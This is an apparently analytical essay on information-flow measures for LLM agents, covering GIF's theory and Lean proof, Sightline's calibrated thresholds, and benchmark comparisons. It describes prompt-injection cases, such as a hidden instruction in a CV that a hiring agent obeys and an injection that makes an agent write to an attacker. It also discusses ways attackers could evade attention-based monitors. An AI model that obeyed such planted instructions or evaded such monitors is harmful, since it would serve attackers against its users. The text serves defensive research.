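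A language model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding. To measure the flow from a span of the input, such as one sentence of the email, we add Gaussian noise $U$ with variance $\tau$ in every coordinate to the span's embeddings and keep the rest of the input fixed. The noise can change the probabilities of the next token, $Y$. The flow from the span is the mutual information $I(U;Y)$ between the noise and the next token. If the model ignores the span, the next token is independent of the noise and the flow is zero.

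Computing this exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation, which combines three matrices:

- $J$, the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each coordinate of the model's last internal state changes with each coordinate of the span.
- $W$ converts that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
- $F$, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to a change in the scores. If $p$ is the list of probabilities, then $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$.

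Together they form

$$M = J^{\top} W^{\top} F\, W J$$

For a small change $u$ in the span, $\tfrac{1}{2}u^{\top}Mu$ approximates how far the token probabilities move. (The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart from samples.) The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $M$ describe how sensitive the output is in different directions. The score of the span is

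$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det(I + \tau M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1 + \tau\lambda_i)$$

This is the exact mutual information of a simpler channel that applies a linear function to $U$ and adds its own Gaussian noise.

Suppose $M$ has eigenvalues 3 and 0 and $\tau = 1$. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_2 4 + \log_2 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 0) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

To a first approximation, only noise in the direction with eigenvalue 3 affects the next token, so that noise contributes the whole bit.

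### The soundness theorem and its Lean proof

The theorem that justifies the score is that

$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau) \qquad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ does. The theorem assumes that, close to the original input, the linear approximation of the model's internal state is off by at most a constant times the square of the change.

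The true flow is the average distance from each noisy output distribution to their common average. That common average is hard to compute, so the proof replaces it with the distribution for the original input, which cannot make the result smaller. For small noise, the new quantity is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}$ times the trace of $M$ (the sum of its eigenvalues), plus an error of $o(\tau)$. The trace expression exceeds the score by at most $\tfrac{\tau^2}{4}(\text{tr}\,M)^2$, which is also $o(\tau)$.

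Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. This establishes that the inequality follows from the assumptions, but not that a deployed model satisfies them or that the code that computes the scores is correct.

The theorem is severely limited because it applies only as $\tau \to 0$ and gives no bound for any particular amount of noise. For example, in a small model from *Sightline*, a study of the same problem, one input number $u$ decides between the tokens "approve" and "reject", with scores of $20u$ and 0. The model almost certainly outputs "approve" at $u = 1$ and "reject" at $u = -1$. But near $u = 1$, a tiny change in $u$ has almost no effect on the probabilities, so $M$ is only $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

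With $\tau = 1$, the score is therefore about 0.0000006 bits. The actual mutual information is about 0.58 bits, because noise of that size makes $u$ negative about 16% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, but reading the score as an upper limit at $\tau = 1$ would give a limit about a million times too low.

An attacker rewrites an email rather than adding small amounts of noise to its embeddings. Replacing "approve" with "reject" is a large jump from one embedding to another, so a score for small changes around the original sentence doesn't bound the effect of a different sentence.

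The theorem also bounds mutual information, which, as Smith showed, is a poor guide to the chance of guessing a secret in one try.

### Estimating the score with random probes

Computing $M$ exactly would take one backward pass through the model for each coordinate of its internal state, or between 2,880 and 5,376 passes for two of the larger models tested. Štorek and colleagues estimate the trace instead. They draw a random vector $z$, called a probe, and compute $z^{\top}Mz$, which takes only a few passes. Averaging this number over many probes gives an estimate of the trace of $M$.

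In the example with eigenvalues 3 and 0, a probe with coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ along the two eigenvectors gives $3z_1^2$. Since $z_1^2$ averages 1, the results average 3, which is the trace.

The system therefore reports an estimate of the trace, not of the log-determinant. The trace still gives an upper limit on the score, but a looser one. In the example, $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\text{tr}\,M$ is 1.5 nats, or 2.16 bits, compared with a score of 1 bit. The Lean development assumes the accuracy of the probe method and proves what follows from it.

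To check the estimates, Štorek and colleagues computed exact traces for 150 output tokens. Even with the fewest probes they tried, the estimates ranked the input tokens in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The values themselves were inaccurate, with a relative error of 36% even with the most probes.

### Tests on agents

In the paper's main example, a company's agent screens job applicants. Its instructions require five years of experience with Python and machine learning. One CV shows two years of JavaScript and contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the hidden instruction, which scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the company's own instructions and 16 for the rest of the text.

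The ranking is convincing, but the values in bits are hard to take literally. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so the flow into one token can't be 82 bits. Either the figure combines several tokens, or the simpler channel has overstated the flow because its output has no such limit.

Štorek and colleagues ran six open models on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents disclose private data. They compared GIF with six baselines, including language-model judges, RTBAS's attention scores, and a simpler gradient method that considers only the token the model chose.

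They ranked the input tokens for each tool call instead of applying a threshold to the scores, because the scores of different methods aren't calibrated to a common scale. They then measured what share of the top $k$ tokens belonged to the known injection or private data, and checked whether this share was higher in runs with a violation than in runs without one. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models. AUROC is the probability that a random run with a violation ranks above a random run without one, so guessing would give 0.50.

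| | AgentDojo, top 5 | AgentDojo, top 50 | MSB, top 5 | MSB, top 50 | AgentDAM, top 5 | AgentDAM, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Simpler gradient | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| RTBAS attention | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly beats the attention scores here, but it's barely better than the simpler gradient, so most of its ranking performance comes from using gradients rather than from the information theory. The test also relies on knowing which tokens are the attack, and this information isn't available in a real system.

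In a more realistic test, a language model judged the tool call from only the one to three spans marked as most influential. It did about as well as or better than a judge that read the whole run. With one span, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. But a model then decides what to release, so the system has an error rate instead of a guarantee.

Scores computed with one model also seem to work for analysing another. When Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse runs of GPT-OSS 120B, a model 200 times larger, the judge's F1 score changed by at most 0.7 points. This is useful for commercial models whose weights are secret. However, the soundness theorem applies only to the model whose Jacobian goes into $M$.

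In one AgentDojo run, an injection contained an instruction to forward somebody's email to the attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent the wrong text, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure, though an auditor would want to know about such a run. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injection.

In another example, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but left out a home address. GIF gave the address a flow of zero, which Štorek and colleagues describe as certifying zero flow. The theorem doesn't support that reading, because a score of zero rules out only a first-order effect of small changes. Fairoze and colleagues found that a model can reveal a protected number by avoiding it.

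### Confident answers and calibrated errors

Cases like the "approve" example are fairly common. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that the trace of $M$ shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its next token, as long as the Jacobian stays bounded. For about one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token. These outputs include short decisions, which are often what a policy needs to control.

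Attention doesn't have this weakness, since a model can attend strongly to a word even when it gives its answer a probability near 1. But Xu and colleagues also prove that attention alone can't establish which inputs influenced an output. A model may attend to an input without using it, and an input that gets almost no attention may still be able to change the output.

The tool Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention correspond to real use of an input. It then sets its threshold from the error rate the designer accepts. Suppose the designer accepts missing 1% of real flows and has 999 groups of labelled examples. Sightline picks one real flow at random from each group, sorts their scores, and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new real flow comes from the same source as the examples, the probability that it scores below the threshold and is missed is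 at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

This calibration works for any score, which makes a fair comparison possible. Xu and colleagues applied it to prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source repositories, with four models, and measured how many unnecessary labels each method removed while missing about 1% of real flows:

| | Unnecessary labels removed, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Sightline | 43.9–65.6% |
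| RTBAS | 14.7–29.4% |
| GIF, summed over 32 output tokens | 0.6–12.1% |

RTBAS does better than GIF here, the reverse of what Štorek and colleagues found. The two tests measure different things. A ranking can put an attack near the top even if many of its scores are close to zero, but a threshold that must catch nearly all real flows has to be set below those scores, so it removes almost nothing. The implementations also differed, since Štorek and colleagues ranked tokens by attention, while Xu and colleagues trained RTBAS's neural network on their own examples.

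Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo runs by a Qwen3-8B agent, with a miss rate of 3.9%. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still caught all 34 attack calls. With only 34 calls, the true miss rate on such attacks could be up to about 8%.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and attackers have an incentive to craft cases that don't. An attacker could look for wording that affects the output while receiving little attention, which Xu and colleagues prove is possible in principle.

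Sightline's definition of a real flow is also narrow. An input counts only if the output visibly reflects it, as judged by three language models. The hidden numbers that trained decoders recovered from harmless replies would probably not count as flows. Sightline also removes labels without having the model regenerate the answer, so the original text is released under the lower label with any information it still carries.

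### Graded labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a main research challenge for information flow control in agents is separating the flows that a model has mixed together. It proposes graded labels as an alternative to all-or-nothing ones. A payment would be labeled slightly untrusted if an email barely affected it, and highly untrusted if the email supplied the account number.

Sightline's results suggest how much this could help. If half of the unnecessary labels disappeared, the assistant could complete many more tasks, and the user would have fewer requests to approve. But a policy would need a threshold for the grade, and GIF's scores aren't calibrated for setting one.

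The grades would also need a running total, like Trident's budget. Otherwise an attacker could stay below the threshold at every step and still strongly influence the whole run.

A more basic difficulty is that a measured influence depends on the behaviour of the particular model tested. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and requires a security argument to hold whatever the model does. The join rule meets this requirement, but a measured influence doesn't. To keep the guarantee, a designer could enforce the ordinary label on payments and use the influence score only to help the user decide, for example by showing in the approval request which line of the email the account number seems to have come from.
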